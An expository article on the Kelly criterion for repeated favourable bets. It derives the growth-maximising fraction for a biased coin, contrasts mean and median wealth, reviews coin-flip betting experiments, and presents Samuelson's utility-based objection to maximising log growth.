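# Modelling wealth under repeated bets: the independent coin-toss model and where real betting departs from it

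## The standard model: staking a fixed fraction on a biased coin

A standard problem in probability and decision theory is how much of their capital a bettor should stake on each of a long run of favourable bets, meaning bets that make a profit on average. A card player with an edge over the casino faces this problem, and so does an investor deciding how much of a fund to put into shares. Each win or loss changes the amount available for the next bet, so capital compounds, and its path over time is a random process. Its long-run behaviour depends heavily on the share staked each time, and the same favourable bet can make one bettor rich and ruin another who stakes too much.

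The simplest version of the model replaces the cards or shares with a biased coin. John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked it out in 1956, and the theory that grew from it is usually called the Kelly criterion.

### Wealth as a product

Suppose the coin lands in the bettor's favour with probability p > 1/2 and against the bettor with probability q = 1 − p. The bet pays even money, so the bettor wins or loses an amount equal to the stake. The return per unit staked, r, is therefore +1 with probability p and −1 with probability q. Its expected value, E[r] = p − q = 2p − 1, is the edge. At p = 0.6, the edge is 0.2, an expected gain of 20 cents per dollar staked.

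The bettor starts with wealth W_0 and always stakes the same fraction f of current wealth. Before toss k the bettor holds W_(k−1) and stakes f times that amount, so the toss changes wealth by f W_(k−1) r_k:

W_k = W_(k−1) (1 + f r_k)

Applying this rule n times gives

W_n = W_0 (1 + f r_1)(1 + f r_2) … (1 + f r_n)

Each win multiplies wealth by 1 + f, and each loss multiplies it by 1 − f. After n tosses with S wins, wealth is W_n = W_0 (1 + f)^S (1 − f)^(n − S). Kelly (1956) wrote it in this form in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*.

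Here is a path of ten tosses, with six wins and four losses, for a bettor who starts with $100 and stakes a fifth of current wealth each time.

| Toss | Result | Wealth | ln(W_k / W_0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | win | $120.00 | 0.182 |
| 2 | win | $144.00 | 0.365 |
| 3 | loss | $115.20 | 0.141 |
| 4 | win | $138.24 | 0.324 |
| 5 | loss | $110.59 | 0.101 |
| 6 | loss | $88.47 | −0.122 |
| 7 | win | $106.17 | 0.060 |
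| 8 | win | $127.40 | 0.242 |
| 9 | loss | $101.92 | 0.019 |
| 10 | win | $122.31 | 0.201 |

Multiplication does not depend on order, so any other arrangement of six wins and four losses also ends at $122.31. If the four losses come first, wealth drops to $40.96 and then climbs to $122.31. If the six wins come first, it rises to $298.60 and then falls to the same amount. The order still matters a good deal to a bettor who might get discouraged and stop halfway.

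A win and a loss together multiply wealth by (1 + f)(1 − f) = 1 − f². At f = 0.2 this is 0.96, a loss of 4%. The bettor therefore needs more wins than losses to break even, and the surplus required grows with f.

### What the model takes for granted

Hakobyan and Lototsky (2025), in *Optimal Betting*, use the name "standard model" for a product of this kind with a general return r, of which the coin is the simplest case. For the coin, the assumptions are these:

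- The tosses are independent and identical. Earlier results carry no information about the next toss, and the coin's bias never drifts.
- The bettor knows p exactly.
- Payoffs are even, so the return takes only the values +1 and −1.
- Bets come one at a time, and each settles before the bettor places the next.
- Money is infinitely divisible, so a fifth of any sum, however small, is a possible stake.
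- The bettor neither borrows nor sells short. This keeps f between 0 and 1. The remaining 1 − f of wealth sits idle and earns no interest.
- The fraction f stays the same throughout, and the other side can always pay.

Some of these assumptions are more harmless than others. No real currency is infinitely divisible, but Thorp (2006), in *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market*, cites his earlier work with Walden, in which they found a negligible chance of going broke when the minimum bet is small relative to starting capital. Staking a constant fraction is plausible because every toss offers the same odds, so a bettor with $50 faces the same problem as a bettor with $100, in smaller units.

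It is stranger to assume that the opponent has unlimited funds. *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (Haghani and Dewey, 2016) describes an experiment in which players started with $25 and bet for half an hour on a simulated coin with a 60% chance of heads. Haghani and Dewey estimated that this allowed about 300 flips, and that a player who staked 20% of their money on each flip and won every time would be owed about $14 trillion trillion. They capped the payout at $250. Assuming that the bettor knows p is also demanding. The instructions stated the 60% figure in bold, but only three quarters of the players who answered a question about it afterwards believed it.

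The general definition in Hakobyan and Lototsky requires the squared logarithm of 1 + r to have a finite expected value. The coin strictly fails this requirement because a loss gives ln 0, which is minus infinity. This matters only for a bettor who stakes everything (f = 1), and the results that follow hold for any f below 1.

### From a product to a random walk

Products of random numbers are awkward to analyse, and sums are not. Taking natural logarithms of the wealth equation gives

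ln W_n = ln W_0 + ln(1 + f r_1) + … + ln(1 + f r_n)

Log wealth is therefore a random walk, a running total of independent steps that all have the same distribution. A win adds ln(1 + f) and a loss subtracts the larger amount |ln(1 − f)|. At f = 0.2 the steps are +0.182 and −0.223 (last column of the table).

Two classical theorems describe such sums. The law of large numbers guarantees that the average of n independent draws from one distribution converges, with probability one, to the expected value of a single draw as n grows. The central limit theorem describes the gap between the total and n times the expected value. The typical size of this gap grows only like the square root of n, and the distribution of the gap divided by that square root approaches the normal, bell-shaped curve.

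For the coin, the first theorem needs only one line of algebra. Dividing log growth by the number of tosses gives

(1/n) ln(W_n / W_0) = (S/n) ln(1 + f) + (1 − S/n) ln(1 − f)

The share of wins S/n tends to p. The term ln W_0 / n tends to zero, since W_0 is a fixed number. So

ln W_n / n → g(f) = p ln(1 + f) + q ln(1 − f) = E[ln(1 + f r)]

The limit g(f) is the growth rate, the long-run average increase in log wealth per bet. At p = 0.6 and f = 0.2 it is 0.0201, so wealth grows by about 2% a toss over a long run. The ten-toss path above grew at exactly this rate because 60% of its tosses were wins.

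The long-run outcome depends on the sign of g(f), and Thorp sets out three cases. When g(f) is positive, wealth eventually rises above any given level and stays there. When it is negative, wealth shrinks towards zero. When it is exactly zero, wealth keeps swinging between very large and very small values. If f is below 1, no finite run of losses can reduce wealth to zero, so Thorp redefines ruin as wealth ending up below any given positive amount, however small.

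For the central limit theorem the relevant quantity is the variance of a single step, the log-variance v(f). The step has two possible values, ln((1 + f)/(1 − f)) apart, and so

v(f) = pq [ln((1 + f)/(1 − f))]²

Lototsky and Pollok (2020), in *Kelly Criterion*, put both theorems into one expression. Apart from an error that becomes negligible relative to the square root of n,

ln(W_n / W_0) ≈ n g(f) + √(n v(f)) Z

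where Z is a standard normal variable. The first term is the trend and the second is luck. At p = 0.6 and f = 0.2 the log-variance is about 0.039, and after 100 tosses both the trend and one standard deviation of luck come to roughly 2.0. A hundred bets is still early days for this coin.

### Fixed stakes and fixed fractions

A bettor could instead stake the same sum every time. Wealth itself is then a running total, W_0 + s(r_1 + … + r_n) for a stake of s dollars, and it grows linearly on average, by s(p − q) per toss. In an example from Ben Lynn's *The Kelly Criterion*, a bettor with $100 puts $1 on a 60% coin 300 times. The expected profit is $60, and going bust would take 100 more tails than heads. A bettor who staked 1% of current wealth, also starting with a $1 bet, would typically finish with about $180 instead of $160.

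The two rules give similar results with stakes that small, but they diverge with larger ones. On the ten-toss path above, a fixed $20 stake would have finished at $140, ahead of the $122.31 from staking a fifth of wealth. Fixed stakes do better at first because a win and a loss of $20 cancel exactly. But on paths with the expected 60% of wins, the fixed fraction overtakes after about 60 tosses, and by toss 300 it reaches roughly $42,000 against $1,300. A fixed-stake player can also go broke. By the gambler's-ruin formula, this happens with probability (q/p)^5, about 13%, to a player who starts with enough for five $20 stakes and has no limit on the length of play. The proportional bettor stakes less after losses and more after wins.

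The logarithm is used only because of this compounding. Kelly imagined a gambler whose wife allows him one dollar a week and forbids him to reinvest his winnings. He should maximise his expected profit on each bet. For a gambler who reinvests, Kelly argued, the logarithm is the right quantity to average because it "is additive in repeated bets" and the law of large numbers applies to it.

Staking a constant proportion does not seem to come naturally. Of the 61 finance students and young professionals in Haghani and Dewey's experiment, 18 bet their whole balance on a single flip at some point. Others bet small constant amounts or raised their stakes after losing. A fifth reached the maximum payout, while 28% went bust even though the coin favoured them. In simulations, players who steadily staked between 10% and 20% of their balance reached the maximum payout about 95% of the time.

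### Mean wealth and typical wealth

The obvious aim, the largest possible expected wealth, leads to disaster. Because the tosses are independent, the expected value of the product is the product of the expected values:

E[W_n] = W_0 (1 + f(p − q))^n

Expected wealth increases with f up to f = 1, so a bettor who wants to maximize it should stake everything on every toss. Ferguson gives an example of this in *The Kelly Betting System for Favorable Games*, with a winning probability of 2/3 and 20 daily bets. Expected wealth after the last bet is about 315 times the starting amount. The bettor has a 0.03% chance of holding more than a million times the starting amount and a 99.97% chance of holding nothing.

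The gap between mean and typical results is less glaring at moderate fractions, and easier to miss. Take p = 0.6 and f = 0.4. Expected wealth grows by a factor of 1 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 1.08, or 8% a bet. The growth rate is

g(0.4) = 0.6 ln 1.4 + 0.4 ln 0.6 ≈ −0.0024

which is below zero. Five tosses contain three wins and two losses on average, and 1.4³ × 0.6² is 0.988, so a bettor with ordinary luck loses a little over 1% in every five tosses. In the long run this bettor's wealth tends to zero with probability one, even as its expected value goes to infinity.

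The next table shows the effect of staking different fractions, starting with $100, over 100 tosses of the 60% coin. The median is the result with exactly 60 wins, which equals $100 times e^(100 g(f)).

| Fraction staked | Mean wealth | Median wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $724 | $450 |
| 0.2 | $5,050 | $749 |
| 0.4 | about $220,000 | $78 |
| 1 | about $8.3 billion | $0 |

At f = 0.4, a bettor needs at least 70 wins in 100 tosses to finish above the mean, which happens in about one run in 40. When each outcome is weighted by the wealth it produces, wins make up 0.84/1.08, or 78%, of the total. Most of the mean therefore comes from runs with about 78 wins, and the chance of getting that many or more is around one in 9,000.

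Young (2009), in *Large deviations*, calls the distinction between the mean and the most probable value the least intuitive feature of random products. It also makes simulations misleading. *Random multiplicative processes*, a teaching note that cites a 1990 tutorial by Redner, explains that ordinary outcomes dominate a small simulation, and the computed average fluctuates greatly until there are enough runs to sample the rare ones properly. A simulation of a few hundred bettors at f = 0.4 would probably give an average far below the true mean.

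The gap between mean and median wealth persists at sensible stakes. For 300 flips at f = 0.2, starting from $25, Haghani and Dewey calculated a mean of $3,220,637 and a median of $10,504. Both figures are correct. The growth rate describes the median, and economists and mathematicians have long disputed whether a bettor should care more about the median than the mean.

### Where the model comes from

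Daniel Bernoulli brought the logarithm into the subject in 1738, more than two centuries before Kelly. His *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* proposed that the value of an extra coin is inversely proportional to the wealth of the person who receives it. By this measure, a gamble is worth the geometric mean of the fortunes it may lead to. Bernoulli considered two players with 100 ducats each who stake 50 on a fair game. Each ends with either 50 or 150 ducats, and the geometric mean, √(50 × 150), is less than 87, so each in effect loses more than 13 ducats by playing. A player with 200 ducats who makes the same bet loses only about 6. In the notation of the coin model, the two geometric means are W_0 e^(g(f)) at p = 0.5, with f = 0.5 and f = 0.25 respectively.

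Bernoulli, who studied single gambles, justified the logarithm by the value of money to its owner. Kelly avoided this premise by studying endless sequences of bets. His gambler receives tips about results over a noisy telegraph wire, and the best attainable growth rate, in base-two logarithms, equals the rate at which the wire transmits information, as defined by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. Kelly compared only strategies that stake in the same way on every bet. In *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games* (1961), Leo Breiman included strategies that change with past results and proved that none of them does better in the long run than the best fixed strategy. He credited Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage with noticing that staking more than a critical fraction ruins the player even in a favourable game.

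Shannon showed Edward Thorp Kelly's paper in 1960, shortly after Thorp had worked out how to gain an edge at blackjack by counting cards. Thorp used the theory in casinos before moving on to securities. *Portfolio Choice and the Kelly Criterion* (Thorp, 1971) reported that an institutional investor guided by the criterion had outperformed each of roughly 400 mutual funds in 1970. Thorp later said he had bet $80 billion in the markets over thirty years.

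Even blackjack does not fit the coin model exactly. Thorp notes that if every hand were an independent, favourable, even-money bet, the player could stake a fraction of capital equal to the edge. But real players must make small unfavourable bets while they wait for a good deck, some hands pay more than even money, and a player may have several hands in progress at once. Across betting and investment, the four most common departures from the coin model are payoffs with more than two values, continuous trading, a random number of bets, and several positions open at the same time.

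## Finding the fraction that makes capital grow fastest

Long-run growth is fastest at the value of f that maximizes g(f) = p ln(1 + f) + q ln(1 − f). For an even-money coin, that value is the edge.

### The Kelly fraction

Differentiating g(f) and putting its two terms over a common denominator gives the slope of the growth curve:

g′(f) = (p − q − f) / (1 − f²)

For f between 0 and 1 the denominator is positive, so the slope has the same sign as p − q − f. Growth improves as the stake rises towards p − q and worsens beyond it, which puts the maximum at

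f* = p − q = 2p − 1

The fraction that makes capital grow fastest is called the Kelly fraction. For the 60% coin it is 0.2, so a bettor with $25 stakes $5, then $6 after a win or $4 after a loss. When p is 1/2 or less, the growth rate falls as the fraction rises from zero, so the best stake is zero.

The second derivative, g″(f) = −p/(1 + f)² − q/(1 − f)², is negative for every f, so the curve is concave (it bends downwards throughout) and has only one peak. Concavity also means that capital grows more slowly when the fraction staked varies around an average than when it always equals that average.

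At the peak, a win multiplies wealth by 1 + f* = 2p and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f* = 2q. The two possible results therefore stand in the same ratio as their probabilities, 1.2 to 0.8 for the 60% coin. Putting these values into g(f) and using p + q = 1 gives the maximum growth rate:

g(f*) = p ln(2p) + q ln(2q) = ln 2 + p ln p + q ln q

The maximum growth rate of log wealth is ln 2 per toss for a coin that always wins, so wealth doubles on every toss, and zero for a fair coin. At p = 0.6 the rate is 0.0201, so typical wealth doubles in ln 2 / 0.0201, or about 34 bets.

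Lototsky and Pollok misprint the maximum growth rate as p ln(p/(1 − p)) + (2 − p) ln(2 − 2p). The factor (2 − p) should be 1. The misprinted formula gives −0.069 at p = 0.6, but the maximum can't be negative because a bettor who stakes nothing has a growth rate of zero.

The rule also works when the coin's bias changes from toss to toss, provided the bias always favours the same side and the bettor knows its current value. Log wealth is a sum with one term per toss, so the bettor can maximise each term separately. Thorp gives the fraction of wealth to stake on toss i as p_i − q_i, where p_i and q_i are the chances of winning and losing that toss.

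### Why the curve is flat at the top

It helps to split the growth rate into a gain and a cost. Writing m for the edge p − q,

g(f) = (m/2) ln[(1 + f)/(1 − f)] + ½ ln(1 − f²)

The first term is the gain from having more wins than losses. The second is the cost of compounding, which arises because a win and a loss together multiply wealth by 1 − f². For small f, the gain is close to mf and the cost is close to f²/2, so

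g(f) ≈ mf − f²/2

The gain in growth is proportional to the stake, while the reduction is proportional to its square, so at small stakes the reduction is small compared with the gain. At f = m, a slight increase in the stake removes as much growth as it adds, and at f = 2m the reduction cancels the gain entirely. The maximum growth is approximately m²/2, which is 0.02 for the 60% coin.

Many bettors prefer fractional Kelly, which means staking a fixed proportion c of the Kelly fraction. Setting f = cm in the approximation gives a growth rate of (2c − c²) times the maximum. Growth is therefore about three quarters of the maximum at both half Kelly (c = ½) and one and a half times Kelly (c = 1½), and zero at double Kelly (c = 2).

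Here are the exact and approximate growth rates for the 60% coin. The last column gives the number of bets it takes typical wealth to double, or to halve where growth is negative.

| Fraction | g(f) | mf − f²/2 | Share of maximum | Bets to double or halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0088 | 0.0088 | 43% | doubles in 79 |
| 0.10 | 0.0150 | 0.0150 | 75% | doubles in 46 |
| 0.15 | 0.0188 | 0.0188 | 94% | doubles in 37 |
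| 0.20 | 0.0201 | 0.0200 | 100% | doubles in 34 |
| 0.25 | 0.0188 | 0.0188 | 93% | doubles in 37 |
| 0.30 | 0.0147 | 0.0150 | 73% | doubles in 47 |
| 0.35 | 0.0077 | 0.0088 | 38% | doubles in 89 |
| 0.40 | −0.0024 | 0 | below zero | halves in 283 |
| 0.45 | −0.0162 | −0.0113 | below zero | halves in 43 |
| 0.50 | −0.0340 | −0.0250 | below zero | halves in 20 |

A bettor who misses the Kelly fraction by five percentage points in either direction loses only 6% or 7% of the growth. Missing by ten points loses about a quarter of the growth, and missing by twenty loses all of it.

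### Staking too much

The growth rate of the 60% coin falls back to zero at about f_c = 0.389, a little below twice f*. No simple formula gives f_c exactly, but carrying the expansion further gives f_c ≈ 2m − (4/3)m³, so f_c is almost exactly twice the Kelly fraction when the edge is small. This doesn't hold for large edges. At p = 0.9 the Kelly fraction is 0.8, and f_c is about 0.998, far less than twice that.

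Between f* and f_c, wealth still grows in the long run, but a smaller stake would give the same growth. Stakes of 10% and 30% on the 60% coin give almost the same growth rate, yet the swings in log wealth are about three times as large at 30%. Above f_c, even a favourable bet ruins the bettor, though Thorp notes that such a player can win faster for a while before the losses show.

A high average return can hide the danger of betting too much. *The Kelly Model for gambling and investing* (Tijms, 2022) retells a story by the mathematician John Allen Paulos about an investor who starts with $10,000 and puts all his money into a different dotcom stock each week. Each stock is equally likely to gain 80% or lose 60%, so the expected return is 10% a week. After a year with 26 good weeks and 26 bad ones, he has $1.95. In Tijms's simulations, only 5.8% of such investors finished the year ahead, compared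 with about 70% of those who invested 5/24 of their money each week, the Kelly fraction for these unequal payoffs.

Smaller edges leave less room for error. With a 53% coin, the example Thorp uses, the Kelly fraction is 0.06 and f_c is about 0.1197. The maximum growth rate is 0.0018, so doubling takes about 385 bets. The edge is less than a third of the 60% coin's, and the growth rate is about an eleventh as large because it varies with the square of the edge. A bettor who staked 20% on this coin would typically lose half their wealth every 84 bets.

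### How people bet on a 60% coin

Haghani and Dewey paid their 61 players in real money, up to the $250 limit. The group, 49 men and 12 women, included 14 junior employees of two asset management firms. They played in supervised half-hour sessions, starting with $25, and could bet any amount they held on heads or tails. They knew there was a payout limit, but learned the amount only if they placed a bet that could reach it.

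At the Kelly fraction, a typical player would turn $25 into $250 in about 114 flips. The actual players averaged 119 flips each, and 59.6% of all flips came up heads, so the group had ordinary luck. Their average payout was $91. A third finished with less than $25, including the 28% who went bust, which Haghani and Dewey defined as ending with under $2. About half the group neither went bust nor reached the limit, and these players ended with an average of $75.

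The average bet was 15% of the player's balance, which would have been an excellent stake if players had kept to it. But they switched between very small and very large bets, which lowers growth because the growth rate is a concave function of the fraction staked. A player who stakes 30% on half the flips and nothing on the others also averages 15%, but grows at 0.0074 per flip instead of the 0.0188 from a constant 15% stake. The 18 players who staked everything on one flip took a 40% risk of immediate ruin if they chose heads and a 60% risk if they chose tails.

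The bets on tails are harder to explain. Forty-one players made at least one, and 29 of them made more than five. On average, a 15% bet on tails undoes the growth from two 15% bets on heads. Some of these players may have doubted the stated odds. Haghani and Dewey thought this was unlikely to be the main reason, because the 13 players who bet on tails most often tended to do so just after a run of heads. That looks more like the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of one result makes the other more likely.

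Only five players said they had heard of the Kelly criterion, and it didn't seem to help two of them. One barely doubled the $25, and the other had only broken even after about 100 flips. The players also didn't improve with practice, as their mistakes were about as large late in the game as early on.

### What the payout limit changes

The Kelly fraction maximises growth over an unlimited run of bets, so it is not the best strategy for this game, in which players had time for about 300 bets and gained nothing from wealth above $250. Haghani and Dewey acknowledged this and suggested starting with 10% or 15%, then cutting the fraction after discovering the limit. Their simulated players reached the limit about 70% of the time with stakes of 5% or 40%, compared with 95% for stakes between 10% and 20%. Wealth grows slowly with a 5% stake, typically taking 263 flips to reach $250. At 40%, typical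 wealth shrinks slightly, but the swings are so wide that most players reach $250 at some point and can stop there.

The blog post *Investing Lessons from Gambling on Coin Flips* (Michael James on Money, 2016) solves the game exactly for a player who knows the limit, has exactly 300 bets and wants the highest expected payout. The solution works backwards from the last bet, where a player with less than $125 should stake everything and a richer player should stake just enough to reach $250. This gives the value of every possible balance before the last bet, which determines the best second-to-last bet, and so on back to the start. Optimal play earns $246.60 on average and reaches $250 with a probability of 98.64%. Any first bet from $1.99 to $3.16 (roughly 8% to 13% of the balance) is equally good, compared with $5 under the Kelly rule.

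The optimal stakes in this game do not depend on the coin's bias, as long as it favours the player. With two bets left, for example, one optimal rule is to stake the difference between the current balance and the nearest of $0, $125 and $250, targets set by the limit and the number of remaining bets. Lowering the chance of heads to 55% reduces the expected payout to $168.56 and halves the Kelly fraction, but leaves every optimal stake the same.

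*The Kelly Coin-Flipping Game* solves the same problem with separately written programs. It confirms the expected payout and finds that the players earned 36.8% of it. It also gives the best first bets for shorter games, rounded to whole dollars. With up to three bets to play, a player with $25 should stake all of it. The first bet falls to $14 in a game of ten bets, $6 in a game of 50 and $3 in a game of 150. A player with many bets left can approach the limit cautiously, but a player near the end has few later bets to save money for.

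Money outside the game is a reason to stake more. *Generalizing the Kelly Strategy* (Viswanathan, 2016) considers a player who values total wealth logarithmically and faces no payout limit. On a single flip of the 60% coin, this player should stake 20% of their total wealth. For someone with $25 in play and $1,000 in the bank, that would be $205, so they should stake the whole $25. In a longer game, going broke early means missing the remaining bets, so the player should hold some money back. With 25 flips to come and outside wealth 1,000 times the initial stake, the best first bet is about 66% of the money in play.

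Viswanathan's result shows that some of the large bets may have been sensible, particularly from players who imagined a very high limit or were running out of time. It is a weaker defence of going all in early in a game of about 300 flips, when the prize was unlikely to be enormous, and it does not justify betting on tails, however much wealth a player had outside the game.

### Later experiments on bet size

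In *Edge & Endowment Insensitivity in Bet Sizing*, Atanasov, Dana and colleagues (2019) later tested whether people adjust their stakes to the edge. They used a similar coin game with small sums, displaying the chance of heads and varying it. Under the Kelly formula, the share of the balance staked should rise one percentage point for every point of extra edge. Among 103 players without advice, it rose by only 0.24 points. Among another 109 who saw the recommended Kelly bet on the screen, it rose by 0.68 points. Players in both groups also staked a smaller share of their balance as it grew, although the share the formula recommends does not depend on the balance.

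Bettors who adjust their stakes too little for the size of the edge can turn a good bet into a losing one. The researchers opened their presentation by asking how much of $100 the audience would stake on a 55% coin and on a 60% coin. The Kelly stake for the 60% coin is $20. Repeatedly staking the same fifth of wealth on the 55% coin would slowly shrink the bettor's wealth in the long run, because one fifth is just above that coin's zero-growth fraction of 0.199.

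Haghani, White and Bell (2024), in *When a Crystal Ball Isn’t Enough to Make You Rich*, tested bet sizing without stating the odds. In November 2023 they gave $50 each to 118 young adults trained in finance, let them trade shares and government bonds with borrowed money after seeing newspaper front pages a day early, and capped payouts at $100. Players guessed the market's direction correctly only 51.5% of the time, and the size of their trades was unrelated to how often they were right. The average payout was $51.62, and 16% of players went bust. This is weaker evidence about bet sizing than the coin games, because the players had to estimate their own edge and most had very little. But Haghani and colleagues calculated that with the same guesses and steady borrowing, at six times capital for shares and eight times for bonds, the average return would have been 10% instead of 3.2%, and nobody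 would have gone bust.

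## Whether the growth rate is the right thing to maximise

The Kelly fraction makes typical wealth grow fastest, but that is a reason to stake it only if the bettor wants fast typical growth. Several theorems support this goal by comparing a Kelly bettor with rivals who bet differently on the same tosses. The economist Paul Samuelson accepted that the Kelly bettor almost always wins such comparisons in the long run, but argued for decades that this does not justify staking the Kelly fraction.

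### What the theorems promise

Let W*_n be the Kelly bettor's wealth after n tosses, and W_n the wealth of a rival who started with the same amount. If the rival always stakes some other fraction f, the logarithm of W*_n / W_n is a random walk whose average step, g(f*) − g(f), is positive. By the law of large numbers, the ratio goes to infinity with probability one, so from some toss onward the Kelly bettor stays ahead.

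Breiman proved a version for rivals who vary their stakes. The rival's shortfall at each bet is g(f*) minus their expected gain in log wealth, given the results so far. Provided the rival never risks everything, W*_n / W_n goes to infinity exactly when the shortfalls add up to infinity. A rival who departs from the Kelly fraction only a few times can therefore stay ahead for ever. For example, a rival who stakes 40% on the first toss of the 60% coin and 20% on every later toss has a 60% chance of permanently holding 1.17 times the Kelly bettor's wealth.

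Comparing only growth rates would miss such differences, and much larger ones. Finkelstein and Whitley (1981), in *Optimal strategies for repeated games*, point out that a fortune that stays at $1 has the same long-run growth rate as one that reaches e^√n dollars after n bets, although the second exceeds $22,000 after 100 bets.

The dominance theorem doesn't specify how long the Kelly bettor will take to get ahead. After 100 tosses of the 60% coin, the Kelly bettor has about a 70% chance of being ahead of a rival who stakes 10% of their wealth on each toss. After 1,000 tosses, the chance is 94%.

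Breiman also studied the expected number of bets needed to reach a target. As the target grows, the rival's expected number minus the Kelly bettor's tends to a limit that is never negative, and is zero only if the rival bets in the same way. The theorem requires that the possible steps in log wealth are not all whole multiples of a single number. Every favourable coin with rational p meets this condition.

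No bet can add more than g(f*) to expected log wealth, so any strategy needs at least ln x / g(f*) bets on average to multiply capital by x. The Kelly bettor needs only slightly more, because the last win can overshoot the target by at most a factor of 1 + f*. With the 60% coin, any strategy needs at least 114 bets on average for a tenfold gain, and the Kelly bettor needs no more than 124. Whatever the target, no other strategy can reach it more than about nine bets sooner on average. Breiman could not find the strategy that minimises the expected time to a given target. He guessed that it follows Kelly up to some level of wealth, then stakes just enough to reach the target with one win.

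Another result holds after any number of bets. For every rival,

E[W_n / W*_n] ≤ 1

With the coin, a win multiplies the Kelly bettor's wealth by 2p and the rival's by 1 + f, while a loss multiplies them by 2q and 1 − f. The expected factor by which one toss changes the ratio is

p (1 + f)/(2p) + q (1 − f)/(2q) = (1 + f)/2 + (1 − f)/2 = 1

This is true of any f the rival chooses in the light of earlier tosses, so the expected ratio stays at exactly 1.

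*Game-Theoretic Optimal Portfolios* (Bell and Cover, 1988) gives a short proof for general bets that E[S/S*] ≤ 1, where S* is the outcome with the highest expected logarithm and S is the outcome of another bet with the same capital. If a small share λ of the capital is moved into the other bet, the mixture cannot have a higher expected logarithm than S*, so E ln(1 + λ(S/S* − 1)) ≤ 0. Dividing by λ and letting it shrink to zero gives the result. The inequality can be strict when the Kelly bettor already stakes everything. For example, if a bet always wins, anyone who stakes less than everything on it is certain to end up with less than the Kelly bettor.

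A quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 has at most a 1/k chance of reaching k. So no strategy has more than a 10% chance of holding ten times the Kelly bettor's wealth at a given date.

Finkelstein and Whitley warned against concluding from expected wealth ratios that the Kelly bettor does better on average. They proved that the ratio of the Kelly bettor's wealth to a rival's, W*_n / W_n, has an expected value of at least 1, and exactly 1 only if the rival bets as Kelly does. Against a rival who stakes 10% of wealth on the 60% coin, the expected value is 2.73 after 100 tosses. But with the coin, the inverse ratio, W_n / W*_n, has an expected value of 1 whatever the rival's strategy. They thought that anyone who takes the first average as evidence for Kelly should also take the second as evidence that the choice of strategy makes no difference.

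The ratio inequality does settle a contest in which two investors each try to finish with more money, but Kelly betting alone is not enough to win it. On a single toss of the 60% coin, a rival who stakes 21% finishes slightly ahead of the Kelly bettor 60% of the time. More generally, *Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited* (Tal and Tran, 2020) shows that the strategy most likely to beat a given opponent depends on the opponent and the number of rounds.

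*Competitive Optimality of Logarithmic Investment* (Bell and Cover 2011, a reprint of a 1980 paper) gives the solution. Each player should first gamble at fair odds, exchanging each dollar for a random amount spread evenly between $0 and $2, and then invest the proceeds to maximise their expected logarithm. The preliminary gamble removes the advantage of a tiny lead. The probability that its result falls below any amount z is at most z/2, so the rival's chance of winning is at most half the expected ratio, and therefore at most one half.

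Kelly betting also has a claim to maximise median wealth. Ethier (2004), in *The Kelly system maximizes median fortune*, proved a general version of this and argued that the property is desirable. For fixed fractions on the coin, median wealth is W_0 e^(n g(f)) when np is a whole number, so f* maximises it. For other values of n, the fraction that maximises the median can differ from f* by up to 2/n. On one toss, staking everything gives the highest median, because the median result is a win.

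Bettors who can vary their stakes may achieve a much higher median than the Kelly bettor. Over five tosses of the 60% coin, one plan turns $100 into about $291 with a probability of 51% and loses everything otherwise, so its median is about $291, compared with $110.59 for the Kelly bettor. A high median is a weak reason to choose a plan unless the rest of the distribution is also acceptable.

### Samuelson's objection

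In *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big*, Samuelson (1979) conceded that a person who maximises the expected logarithm of wealth will "with odds that go to one as N soars, beat me", where N is the number of bets. But his aim was not to finish ahead of someone else. Economists usually describe a person's attitude to risk by a utility function, which assigns a value to each level of wealth, and assume that the person prefers the gamble with the highest expected utility. A small chance of a very good or very bad result can decide which gamble that is.

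Samuelson (2011), in *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences of Investing*, a reprint of a 1971 article, calls it a "false corollary" that Kelly betting must give the highest expected utility once the sequence of bets is long enough. The counterexample is power utility, which assigns wealth W a utility of W^h / h for some h below 1, with ln W as the limiting case h = 0. Bettors with a higher h are more willing to take risks.

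After n bets at a fixed fraction f, expected power utility is

(W_0^h / h) [p(1 + f)^h + q(1 − f)^h]^n

The number of bets enters only as the exponent, so the same f is best for every n. It remains best if the number of bets is random, as long as that number does not depend on the tosses. Setting the derivative of the bracket to zero gives p(1 + f)^(h−1) = q(1 − f)^(h−1), or

(1 + f)/(1 − f) = (p/q)^(1/(1−h))

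At h = 0 this is the Kelly fraction. Varying the fraction from bet to bet does not raise expected utility. With one bet left, the best attainable expected utility is a constant times W^h / h, so with two bets left the bettor faces the same problem, and the same holds for every earlier bet.

The three bettors in the table each start with $100 and make 100 bets on the 60% coin. The last two columns show the guaranteed sum that each bettor would value as much as the whole run of bets.

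| Utility | Best fraction | Growth rate | Median wealth | Value at best fraction | Value at Kelly fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2√W (h = 0.5) | 0.385 | 0.0011 | $111 | $5,050 | $1,979 |
| ln W (h = 0) | 0.200 | 0.0201 | $749 | $749 | $749 |
| −1/W (h = −1) | 0.101 | 0.0151 | $455 | $276 | $100 |

The square-root bettor stakes just less than the zero-growth fraction, so typical wealth takes about 660 bets to double. This is a very poor choice for growth, but by the bettor's own utility it is much better than Kelly betting, and its advantage grows with the number of bets. After 1,000 bets, a Kelly bettor has a 99.9% chance of being ahead of the square-root bettor, yet the square-root bettor would value those bets nearly 12,000 times as highly at the larger fraction as at the Kelly fraction.

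The cautious bettor, with utility −1/W, has the opposite complaint. For this person, a run of Kelly bets of any length is worth exactly the $100 it starts with. A rival who never bets keeps W_0, so the ratio result gives E[W_0 / W*_n] = 1, and the expected value of 1/W*_n never changes. This bettor is therefore indifferent between playing and not playing, even though Kelly wealth goes to infinity with probability one. After 100 tosses, more than half of the expected value of 1/W*_n comes from runs with 50 wins or fewer, which happen less than 3% of the time and leave the bettor with $13 or less.

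Log wealth is roughly normal after many bets, but this does not rescue the long-run argument. In *Fallacy of the log-normal approximation to optimal portfolio decision-making over many periods*, Merton and Samuelson (1972) also rejected the idea that the mean and variance of log wealth are all anyone needs to know. The central limit theorem describes ordinary outcomes well, but expected utility may depend on extreme ones, where small errors in the logarithm compound. For the Kelly bettor on the 60% coin, the normal approximation overstates even expected wealth, by about 7% after 100 bets and 90% after 1,000.

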